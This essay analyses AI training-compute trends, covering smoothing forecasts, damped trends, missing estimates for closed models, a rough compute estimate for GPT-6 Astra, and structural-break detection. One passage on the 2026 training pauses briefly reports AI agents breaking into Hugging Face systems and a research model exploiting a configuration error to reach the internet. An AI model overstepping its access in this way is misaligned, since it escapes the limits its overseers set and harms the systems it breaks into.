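The record at the end of 2020 was 23.49, so the forecast for the end of 2021 is 23.49 + 0.84 = 24.33. The actual value was 24.00, an error of −0.33. With γ = 0.2, the growth rate falls to 0.84 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.77, and the forecast for 2022 is 24.00 + 0.77 = 24.77. With γ = 0.8, it falls to 0.84 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.58, and the forecast for 2022 is 24.58. The actual record for 2022 was 24.43. Repeating these steps for each later year gives the forecast gains below, in OOM.

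| Year | Actual gain | Forecast, fixed trend | Forecast, γ = 0.2 | Forecast, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 2023 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 2024 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| 2025 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Fast updating did worst because its forecast moved too much after each step in the record. Two years of modest growth lowered the forecast to 0.46 just before the largest jump in the series. That jump raised it to 1.11 for a year in which the record didn't move, and the flat year lowered it to 0.22 just before a tenfold rise. Its average error is almost the same as the 0.64 error from forecasting no growth. The fixed trend started too high and was never corrected, but individual steps didn't shift its forecast.

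Five forecasts are very little evidence, and the result is sensitive to one model's release date and to the starting rate. If Google DeepMind had released Gemini Ultra four weeks later, in January 2024, the three mean errors would have been 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39. Their order would be the same, but the gap between the fixed trend and γ = 0.8 would be half as large. With the actual release date, starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 3.2 times a year for all notable models before June 2020 lowers the mean errors to 0.37, 0.40 and 0.56. This change of starting rate affects the fixed trend's mean error more than switching from no updating to γ = 0.2 does.

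At the end of 2025, the three versions happened to give similar estimates. Their growth rates were 0.84, 0.72 and 0.84 OOM per year, and their forecasts for the record at the end of 2026 ranged from 2.6 × 10²⁷ to 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. They would diverge again if 2026 became another year without a new record. The estimated annual growth factor would then fall from 5.3 to 3.8 with γ = 0.2 and from 7.0 to 1.5 with γ = 0.8.

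### Choosing the parameters

Analysts normally choose smoothing parameters by running the method through the historical series, forecasting each observation from those before it, and keeping the parameters with the smallest mean squared one-step error. Gardner and McKenzie did this with a grid search that tried a few combinations of parameters and then made smaller and smaller changes around the best one. Gardner thinks analysts with good search software have no excuse for picking parameters arbitrarily. He also warns that a search can settle on a combination that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so he suggests starting it from several points.

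This works well with long series, or with thousands of series whose random variations average out, but it is unreliable on the compute record. An analyst who chose γ this way at the end of 2022 would have picked 1, the highest value allowed, because growth had been below 0.84 OOM in 2021 and adjusting fully to that would have given the best forecast for 2022. At the end of 2023 the same method gives 0, because that year's jump makes every earlier downward adjustment look like a mistake. A single new observation moves the result from one end of the range to the other. SAS's *Smoothing Weights*, a page of software documentation, notes that optimization sometimes produces weights near zero or one. With this few observations, such a weight is little evidence of how compute grows.

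The data don't determine the level parameter, α, any better. Setting α to 0.5 instead of 1 and keeping the trend fixed at 0.84 gives a mean absolute error of 0.41 OOM, slightly better than 0.43. A lower α carries only part of each jump into the forecast, which helps when large jumps tend to precede quiet periods. But a difference of 0.02 OOM over five forecasts could easily be chance.

Sampling the record every quarter would give 20 changes from 2021 to 2025 instead of five, but 13 of them are zero, which shows only that nobody had yet finished a larger run. A list of the top 10 models contains more information, but using it would mean forecasting something other than the record.

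One-step errors are also an indirect guide to the accuracy of five-year forecasts. Parameters that work well one year ahead may work badly five years ahead, and the six year-end records contain only one five-year outcome to check.

Some methods let the smoothing parameter change with the size of recent errors. In principle, this keeps forecasts stable in normal years and lets them respond quickly after a break. Gardner reviewed many such methods and found that only one, by Taylor, had credible gains in accuracy over a fixed parameter. Taylor tested it on simulated series with outliers and level shifts, and on 1,428 monthly series. His method smooths only the level of a series, and it requires estimating two more numbers from the data, which would be hard with a handful of yearly compute records.

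### Evidence from forecasting competitions

The best evidence on smoothing comes from the M competitions, in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues gave forecasters large collections of business, economic and demographic series and held back the final observations. Gardner and McKenzie fitted each method to the early part of each of the 1,001 series from the first competition, then forecast up to 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months ahead.

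Damping made little difference one or two periods ahead. After that, Holt's method tended to overshoot. At twelve periods its average error was 19.9%, compared with 16.7% for the damped trend. Median errors differed much less (8.8% against 8.4% over all horizons), so damping helped mostly by preventing very large misses.

The advantage came mainly from quarterly and monthly data. In a subset of 111 series, the fitting procedure damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly trends but only about 20% of the yearly ones. Most of the 20 yearly series had a strong trend, and on those the two methods were about equally accurate. Yearly series with strong trends are the closest match to training compute, so this part of the study gives little reason to expect a gain. Gardner and McKenzie also examined FORSYS, a commercial system that damped every series. Its typical errors were low, but some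 were extremely large, and its forecasts ran well below series that kept growing.

Later results were more favourable. Gardner reports that on the 645 yearly series of the third competition, M3, the damped trend had an average error of 17.2%. Choosing a smoothing method separately for each series gave an average error of 18.5% and was less accurate at every horizon from one to six years. Gardner concludes that applying a damped trend to every series is hard to beat. He helped to invent the method, but the comparisons use other researchers' published results. He also cites two studies in which damping did well on strongly trending series. A plausible explanation is that φ, when estimated from such series, can be close to 1, so the trend is barely damped. A forecaster with only six observations can't rely on such an estimate and has to set φ in advance.

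Most of these tests damped a trend in the original units, whereas a trend in log compute is a constant percentage growth rate. Taylor's damped multiplicative trend is closer to damping a trend in log compute, because it shrinks a growth factor towards 1. On the monthly M3 series, its average error was 14.4%, compared with 14.6% for the ordinary damped trend.

The fourth competition, reported in *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. Castle and colleagues drew several principles from it and put damping trends and growth rates first. After the competition, when the outcomes were already public, they devised a very simple method that takes logarithms, halves the average past growth rate and makes a small correction for the last error. On the 23,000 yearly series, its average error was 13.6%, slightly lower than the 13.9%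 of their far more elaborate competition entry.

Halving works on these series because their trends are weak compared with the noise. Castle and colleagues could roughly reproduce the forecast errors in the yearly data by assuming average growth of 2.5% a year with a standard deviation of 10%. In the compute record, the trend is larger than the noise, and simulations by Castle and colleagues suggest that a fixed halving is less suitable in that case. At average growth of 3% a year, halving had an average error of 14.4%, against 13.9% for their best method. At 5% growth, the errors were 16.6% and 14.7%.

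Damping would have worked well on the compute record from the end of 2020, at least from one starting growth rate. Growth of 0.84 OOM a year, damped at φ = 0.9, leads to 26.59 by the end of 2025, close to the actual value of 26.70. Without damping the forecast is 27.69, almost ten times the actual compute. But starting from Epoch AI's lower growth estimate of 3.2 times a year, the undamped forecast is about 0.7 OOM too low and the damped one about 1.3 OOM too low. Damping improved the first forecast because 0.84 was too high a rate for the years that followed, but a forecaster in 2020 could not have used the smoothing formulas to determine which starting rate to trust.

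## Missing and uncertain estimates for the newest models

Compute figures are usually less reliable for recent models than for older ones, but giving recent models more weight assumes they are equally reliable. Poleg warns that recent months in his chart can change as Epoch AI adds models, and that estimates for models with undisclosed details remain uncertain. Many of the newest closed models, whose developers don't release the trained parameters, have no estimate.

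Recency weighting also increases the effect of revisions on the estimated growth factor. Epoch AI revised its compute estimate for Grok 3 by a modest 0.12 OOM. In a fit to the ten record-setting models from GPT-3 to Grok 3, dated to Grok 3's release, this revision lowers the growth factor by 4% with equal weights and by 14% with β = 0.2. A tenfold error in the newest model's compute estimate, which is still possible under Epoch AI's "likely" label, would change the growth factor by a factor of 1.4 with equal weights and 3.6 with β = 0.2.

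### Which models have estimates

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how complete the public record is for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, taking most compute figures from Epoch AI. The sample has 27 closed systems and 35 open-weight ones, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but 19 of the closed systems do not, including all those released in 2026.

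Costa chose systems that were useful for comparing compute with capability, along with some important historical ones, and lists four known omissions. The share of all closed models without an estimate could therefore be higher or lower than 19 in 27. But it makes sense that closed models lack estimates more often than open ones. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, and if the developer also reports the number of training tokens, the six-operations formula gives the compute. Costa concludes that the missing values are unlikely to be ignorable, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open.

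This kind of gap can look like a slowdown. Suppose training compute grows 5.0 times a year for both closed and open-weight models, and open-weight models use a tenth as much as closed ones. For six years the list gains one model of each type a year. In the seventh year the closed developer stops publishing, so the list gains only the open-weight model. Although the true rate is still 5.0, a line fitted to all the listed models now gives growth of 4.6 times a year with equal weights, 4.4 with β = 0.8 and 2.5 with β = 0.2.

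The record would instead stay at the compute of the last published closed model for about 17 months, until open-weight models caught up, and then rise at the old rate. In both cases the size of the error depends on the assumed tenfold gap. If open-weight models used as much compute as closed ones, losing the closed figures would not bias the slope.

Costa's audit suggests that there is too little data to estimate a model's missing compute from its capabilities. It found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a time horizon from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. All seven were closed.

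### What the total includes

Training compute excludes work such as earlier experiments, which can cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Epoch AI also thinks that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

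Reinforcement learning makes the compute used in even the final training run harder to estimate. Generating answers takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on them takes about six more. The total is therefore about eight operations per parameter per generated token if the developer trains on every answer, but about 3.5 if it keeps only a quarter of them. Outsiders rarely know how many tokens the model generated or how many the developer kept. Analysts must also decide whether generating the answers counts as training at all, as they had to with AlphaGo Zero's simulated games.

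Estimating from hardware avoids counting tokens but requires a guess at utilisation. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training on it. At the midpoints of those ranges, an hour of reinforcement learning produces half as many operations as an hour of pretraining. If a company ran the same chips for the same time but moved half of that time from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its training compute would fall by 25%.

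Lower-precision arithmetic has the opposite effect. Recent AI chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI counts both equally. A developer that switches to 8-bit training could therefore double its measured compute with the same chips and utilisation. If it doesn't announce the switch, an analyst who assumes 16-bit speed will get about half the true figure. Epoch AI's spending study uses 16-bit speed unless the developer says otherwise. The older data are also inconsistent, since Epoch AI reports integer operations for some early models.

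A single total also adds together pretraining and reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches models to work through harder problems. Epoch AI points out that compute improves capability differently in each. As the mix shifts, the same growth in FLOP can lead to more or less improvement than before.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the training compute record had grown 4 to 5 times a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ to 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by that date. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train Astra. According to Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, OpenAI hasn't disclosed the parameter count either, so the only way to estimate the compute is from hardware.

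The best source for the number of chips is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said the training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, but gave no details of the model's architecture. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (Lü, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's Aidan Clark linked this number specifically to pretraining. According to The Next Web (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who sold OpenAI the chips, identified them as Grace Blackwells. Nobody has published the exact number of chips.

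The length of the run is less certain. The news site Infobae reports 90 to 120 days but gives no source. With 100 days, exactly 100,000 chips, a speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 35% utilisation, the calculation is

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is a rough calculation for illustration, not a published estimate. It would make Astra's training compute the highest on record, at 1.5 times Grok 4's, but only 24–30% of the projected level. If the calculation is right, growth since Grok 4 has slowed to 1.4 times a year.

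The inputs are too uncertain to support that conclusion. *GPT 6*, a tracker on the website LifeArchitect.ai, quotes OpenAI's chief executive saying on 12 March 2026 that the company was already training what he thought would be the best model in the world. If that was Astra, and training continued until release, it lasted at least 175 days. Some of that time probably went to testing, so 175 days is a generous figure for the run. The next table keeps the chip count at exactly 100,000 and shows how much the result depends on the other assumptions.

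| Days | Utilisation | Precision | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15% | 16-bit | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 | 35% | 16-bit | 7.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 175 | 35% | 16-bit | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 175 | 35% | 8-bit | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

The lowest estimate in the table is below Grok 4's training compute, and the highest is on the trend. More chips would raise all the estimates, as would any reinforcement learning beyond the pretraining that Clark described. An earlier remark by Epoch AI's Josh You suggests a figure near the middle of the table. When the H100 was the standard chip, he told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and 100,000 Grace Blackwells are about as fast as 250,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

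Even if the estimate of 7.6 × 10²⁶ for Astra were exactly right, it would not show that the trend had broken. Astra would be 0.5 to 0.6 orders of magnitude below the projection from Grok 4, but that is about one standard error of the random-walk forecast, and Grok 4 was itself a large step up. Astra would be only 30% below the straight line fitted to the year-end records, which gives about 1.1 × 10²⁷ for early September 2026. Astra also may not be the largest model of 2026, because other companies' closed models lack estimates too.

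Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate of Astra's training compute. *Our latest work*, its list of recent publications up to 3 December 2026, includes nothing on the subject. By then Epoch AI had already tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work tasks.

### Working with incomplete data

The simplest remedy is to use a range for each uncertain model and calculate the forecast across that range. Suppose Astra holds the record at the end of 2026. In the earlier example of Holt's method with γ = 0.8, the estimated growth factor is 2.1 if Astra took 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 5.6 if it took 2.6 × 10²⁷. With γ = 0.2, it is 4.1 or 5.3. A forecaster who entered a single number for Astra would be choosing between a sharp slowdown and no slowdown without evidence for either.

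In a fitted line, the weights can reflect uncertainty as well as age:

weight of model i = β^(age in years) ÷ (s² + uᵢ²)

where s is the standard deviation of models around the trend and uᵢ is the standard error of the model's compute estimate, both in OOM. With s = 0.27, as in the year-end records, and normally distributed errors, an estimate that Epoch AI labels "confident" gets nearly three times the weight of a "likely" one and nearly six times that of a "speculative" one. At β = 0.8, a confident estimate from last year then has more than four times the weight of a speculative one from today. This makes the growth estimate more stable, but also slower to respond if the new model really does mark a change.

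These weights don't help with models that have no estimate. A forecaster can fit the trend twice for those models, once with low values filled in and once with high ones, and report both results. Costa asks forecasters to state how they treat missing data and to decide in advance how they will test their forecasts.

Forecasters can also leave out the latest months until estimates for them settle, but this lengthens the forecast. With the random walk, leaving out the latest year of data raises the standard error for the next year-end record from 0.55 to 0.84 OOM. Any break in the trend also shows up later, by as long as the forecaster waits. Some estimates never settle because the developer never publishes the details. The figure for GPT-4 is still speculative more than three years after its release.

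Chip counts are a possible substitute because companies disclose more about their data centres than about their training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers use. OpenAI has published the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Astra's 100,000 chips would be about 15% of that capacity.

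That share and the length of a run can both change from one model to the next, so growth in chips is a poor measure of growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, half the rate of Epoch's training compute trend. Chip counts are more useful for setting an upper limit on a missing value. If OpenAI had run all 1.7 million H100-equivalents for 100 days at 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the total would have been about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The real figure for Astra must be well below that, since OpenAI also needed chips for its users and for other research.

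## Changes in the growth rate and how late they were seen

If Astra did fall short of the projected level, forecasters would still have to work out whether growth had become slower or had only lost ground once. A lasting change in the growth rate is a change of slope. A one-off gain or loss that leaves the growth rate as it was is a jump in level. Both are structural breaks, and one pair of equations describes them:

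before the break date T: log₁₀ C(t) = a + b₁ × t

from T onwards: log₁₀ C(t) = a + b₁ × T + d + b₂ × (t − T)

The jump is d, and the change in slope is b₂ − b₁. If d is zero, the line bends at T without a gap, and analysts call it kinked.

A lasting fall in the growth rate and a one-off loss of compute can look the same in the data after one year, but they affect a long forecast very differently. If growth slows from 5 to 4 times a year, compute is 0.1 orders of magnitude (OOM) lower than it would otherwise have been after one year and 0.5 OOM lower after five. After a one-off loss of 0.1 OOM, it is still only 0.1 OOM lower after five years.

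### How Epoch AI tested for breaks

In its 2024 article, Epoch AI fitted four curves to each set of models. They were a single straight line, a kinked line, a discontinuous line that can also jump at the break, and a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. A curve with more parameters can nearly always get closer to the data, so a fair comparison needs a penalty for complexity. Epoch AI used the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). For fitted curves like these it is, apart from a constant,

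BIC = n × ln(mean squared residual) + k × ln n

where n is the number of models and k the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. With 150 models, each extra parameter adds 5 points, so it has to improve the fit by more than that. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives a rough scale for the differences. According to Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, less than 2 points is insignificant, 2 to 5 is weak evidence and 5 to 10 is strong.

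For the kinked and discontinuous lines, Epoch AI chose the break date that gave the lowest BIC. It then checked the results by cross-validation, which measures each curve's error on models left out of the fit. It also drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and counted how often each curve had a lower BIC than the straight line.

The table shows each curve's BIC minus the straight line's, so a negative number favours the more complicated curve. The last two columns describe the kinked line.

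| Models | Kinked | Discontinuous | Hyperbolic | Break date | Growth factor after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | +6.2 | +9.5 | +2.7 | Dec 2018 | 5.6 |
| Frontier models (running top 10) | −37.9 | −44.2 | +36.7 | Jan 2018 | 3.3 |
| Frontier models without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | −20.9 | −19.2 | +39.1 | Jan 2018 | 4.2 |
| All notable language models since June 2017 | +10.5 | +12.1 | +10.5 | Sep 2019 | 6.5 |
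| Running top 10 language models | −14.9 | −15.5 | +18.7 | Jun 2020 | 5.0 |

Epoch AI found no robust break in growth among notable models as a whole, though it couldn't rule out an acceleration. At the frontier, the kinked line beat the straight one in 100% of bootstrap samples, with or without the AlphaGo systems. In Epoch AI's preferred summary, which excludes those systems, growth slowed to 4.2 times a year around 2018. The interval for the break date, which Epoch AI labels 80% in the text and 90% in the table, runs from October 2016 to August 2019. For the top language models, the kinked line beat the straight one in 98% of samples, with growth slowing to 5.0 times a year around mid-2020.

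The other checks make the frontier result look less decisive. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kink reduced the cross-validation error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the discontinuous line did slightly worse than the straight one. For Google DeepMind's top models, a break improved the BIC by at least 26 points but raised the cross-validation error, and Epoch AI kept the straight line.

Cross-validation is also an easier test than forecasting because it holds out models at random, so the fit usually includes other models from around the same time. The BIC treats every residual as independent, but models released close together share the same generation of chips and similar budgets. They therefore contain less information than the same number of independent models, and the BIC differences probably overstate the evidence. The bootstrap also treats models as independent because it redraws them one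 at a time.

Epoch AI required at least ten models on each side of a break, because otherwise a couple of unusual releases could be fitted as a new trend. The data can still barely constrain the slope of a short final segment. In the fit to all notable models, the interval for growth after the break ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x per year.

But the rule also prevents the test from finding a very recent break. The record-setting models from GPT-3 to Grok 4 are an extreme case because there are only eleven of them. As of July 2025, the last ten go back to August 2021, so any later break would have fewer than ten models after it, which is too few for the test. The top 10 list gains models faster, which shortens the period in which the test can't find a break but doesn't eliminate it.

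*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a survey of the statistical methods, calls these off-line methods, meaning that they search a given sample for breaks and estimate when they happened. They were not designed to detect breaks as new data come in.

### The breaks of 2010, 2018 and 2020

The clearest change in the growth rate came around 2010, as researchers took up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010 and every 5.7 months from then until 2022. Annual growth therefore rose from about 1.5 times to about 4.3 times. They saw no jump in compute at the changeover, and starting the new period in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changed the result. The older trend is estimated from only 19 models, but its 95% interval of 17 to 29 months is well above the newer trend's interval of 4 to 9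 months.

The level of compute may then have jumped in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues described a new group of large-scale models from big companies that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the existing trend, though they were not confident that the group was separate. Among record-setting models, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time was 7.2 months before the jump and 7.5 months after it, so the growth rate hardly changed.

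A kinked line changes slope without a break, so it can only fit a jump as steep growth followed by slower growth. Some of the apparent 2018 slowdown could therefore be the end of a one-off rise in spending. When Epoch AI allowed for a jump as well as a change of slope, again excluding the AlphaGo systems, it estimated later growth at 4.8 times a year instead of 4.2.

Epoch AI tentatively explains the 2018 slowdown in a similar way. Until then, experiments had been small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly on modest clusters. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Sevilla and colleagues had earlier suggested tight budgets, the difficulty of running such clusters, undisclosed models and the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 as possible causes. The shortage came too late to start a slowdown in 2018,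 though it could have prolonged one. If undisclosed models were the reason, growth slowed less than the published data suggest.

The 2020 break is the point where language models finished catching up, so it doesn't imply a new slowdown at the frontier. But it made a large difference to forecasts based on language models alone, because after five years a straight line at 10.0 times a year ends up 1.5 orders of magnitude above one at 5.0.

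### GPT-5 and whether 2025 was a break

Until GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT had used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in where extra compute was most useful.

Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made it possible to scale up post-training effectively. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it was much cheaper because post-training used so little compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining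 and $2 million of post-training would give the same overall performance. These numbers are rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments and high-quality training data than OpenAI had time for while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

Epoch AI did not expect the saving to last, because post-training compute was growing quickly. It cites one estimate of tenfold growth every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and any further scaling would noticeably increase the total. Epoch AI expected this growth to run into limits within little more than a year. It also expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, but said that shortages of training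 data or reinforcement learning environments could prove it wrong.

Transformer argued that this was a pause, with more emphasis on hardware. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size that the GPT pattern implied for GPT-5, would have used around half of them for three months, while OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years requires ten times as much capacity each year, which Josh You considered unrealistic. The article relies heavily on him, and its author had copy-edited Epoch AI's piece, so it is not independent support for Epoch AI's view.

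Epoch AI's expectation about GPT-6 seems to have been right. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest training run so far. This supports a return to growth, but without a FLOP figure it doesn't establish the rate. The range of possible values for Astra includes 10²⁷ FLOP, so You's expectation that no new pretraining run would reach that size until 2027 may have been too cautious.

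The compute used in the largest training run rose tenfold in 2025 because of xAI, regardless of what OpenAI did, so there was no break in the trend for the largest run that year. But Epoch AI found that two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best-performing models had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by 56. A forecaster who used the compute trend to predict the capabilities of the best models therefore had good reason to see a break.

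### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, growth in training compute met an obstacle that had no precedent in the compute data. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the lab then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

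OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic has also held models back (Siegler, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026).

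These pauses were too short to show up in the data. At growth of 5 times a year, losing two weeks and then 11 days would lower compute by about 10%, even if all training had stopped. That is far smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of a new model's compute. If growth then continued at the old rate, the pauses would shift the trend line down slightly without changing its slope. A delay would have to last about nine months to lower compute by one standard error of the one-year random-walk forecast.

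New safety rules could have a more lasting effect, but the only overhead that OpenAI quantified is also modest. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it covers. If the same overhead applied to a whole training run on a fixed number of chips, it would reduce the compute left for training by a sixth, which would also be a one-off loss.

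No choice of smoothing parameter would have helped predict the pauses, because smoothing only reweights past values of training compute. Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's August slowdown may be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. A forecaster could have estimated the probability of such a pause by considering safety incidents and company policy.

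### How long the 2018 slowdown went unconfirmed

The first public warning came about three years after the break. Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) pointed out that the compute of the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's published trend would have required a run with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute.

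Some of the discussion under the post was about how much compute was used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system. Lyzhov put it at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. An earlier calculation on the same forum had given 2.4 × 10²⁴, which suggested that the trend was roughly on track, and another commenter argued for 6 × 10²². The highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of 40, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether growth had slowed. One reply reported a suggestion that supply disruptions had partly caused the slowdown and that it might be temporary.

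In January 2022, Lohn and Musser argued in *AI and Compute* that the growth rate OpenAI had reported could not last long because of costs, chip supply and engineering difficulties. They thought a slowdown might already have begun. A month later, Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute for large-scale models had doubled every 9.9 months since late 2015, more slowly than for other models, but warned that the difference might be noise.

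Firmer statistical evidence came almost two years later. In December 2023, Lohn compared a kinked line with a straight one for models trained with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute. The kinked line had the better BIC, by 32 points. Epoch AI considers this selection rule more sensitive to outliers than its own top-10 rule, but it reached a similar result in May 2024.

Counting from January 2018, the first warning came after a little over three years, a tentative statistical finding after four, and Epoch AI's strong evidence after more than six. Given Epoch AI's interval for the break date, that last delay could be anywhere from 4.8 to 7.6 years. Some of it was the time until somebody did the analysis, so a forecaster who tested every few months might have detected the change sooner.

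But forecasters who acted on the earliest evidence would have risked predicting too little growth. Lyzhov was right that growth had slowed since OpenAI's post, but the near-standstill he described didn't last. Within two years of his post, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was trained with almost 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

### Why detection takes years

Suppose growth at the frontier fell from 6.9 to 4.2 times a year, or from 0.84 to 0.62 OOM a year, a difference δ of about 0.22. The real fall may have been larger, because the higher figure is Epoch AI's estimate from data before June 2020, which already includes some slower years.

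Suppose also that the forecaster knows the old rate and the break date exactly, and only has to show that the new rate is different. After m years, the average yearly gain has a standard error of K ÷ √m, where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. For the drop to equal two standard errors,

m = (2K ÷ δ)²

Detecting the change takes about 21 years with the compute record's K of 0.50 OOM, and about seven with the K of 0.29 OOM that results from moving Gemini Ultra's release by four weeks. If deviations from the trend don't accumulate and models scatter around a fixed line by 0.27 OOM, five year-end records after the break are enough. A longer list of models can shorten the delay if its errors are reasonably independent. Epoch AI's six-year delay is plausible for a change of this size.

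Holt's method doesn't wait for proof and starts adjusting immediately. With α = 1 and no noise, the error in its growth rate k years after the break would be

(1 − γ)ᵏ × δ

so it shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ each year. The table shows the estimated growth factor when the true one has fallen from 6.9 to 4.2.

| Years after the break | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
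| 1 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Without noise, γ = 0.8 would clearly be best. But when yearly gains are as noisy as the real ones, its growth estimate has a standard error of 0.41 OOM, almost twice the size of the change in growth rate. At γ = 0.2, the standard error is 0.17 OOM.

A forecast for τ years ahead multiplies the remaining error in the growth rate by τ. A five-year forecast with no adjustment for the slowdown will be about 1.1 OOM too high, or a factor of 12. After three years of updating with γ = 0.2, a new five-year forecast is still 0.55 OOM too high, a factor of 3.6. The random-walk formula gives a standard error of 1.58 OOM for a five-year forecast, so even an error of 1.1 OOM would not look unusual.

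A jump in level also distorts the growth rate that Holt's method estimates. If compute rises by one extra OOM in a single year and then returns to its old growth rate, γ = 0.2 raises the estimated growth rate by 0.2 OOM a year. A five-year forecast made right after the jump will be one OOM too high. The effect fades over the following years, but at first the method can't distinguish a jump from faster growth.

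### How much old data to keep after a break

After a break in a trend, keeping the earlier data can make an estimate less variable but also bias it. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 observations whose average changes halfway through. The last 250 give an unbiased estimate of the new average. Using all 500 halves the sampling variance but moves the estimate halfway back towards the old average. The paper's method keeps the longer window unless the two estimates differ by more than a threshold.

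The same comparison for compute growth has a surprising result. Take m yearly gains from after a break and add the m gains before it. The squared bias is δ² ÷ 4, and the variance falls from K² ÷ m to K² ÷ 2m. Adding the old data reduces the expected squared error as long as

m < 2K² ÷ δ²

With δ = 0.22, that holds for almost 11 years after the break if K = 0.50, and for between three and four years if K = 0.29. A forecaster who knew that growth had slowed in 2018 could still have done better for several years by keeping some of the older data. This is also why slow updating beat fast updating in the earlier trial of Holt's method.

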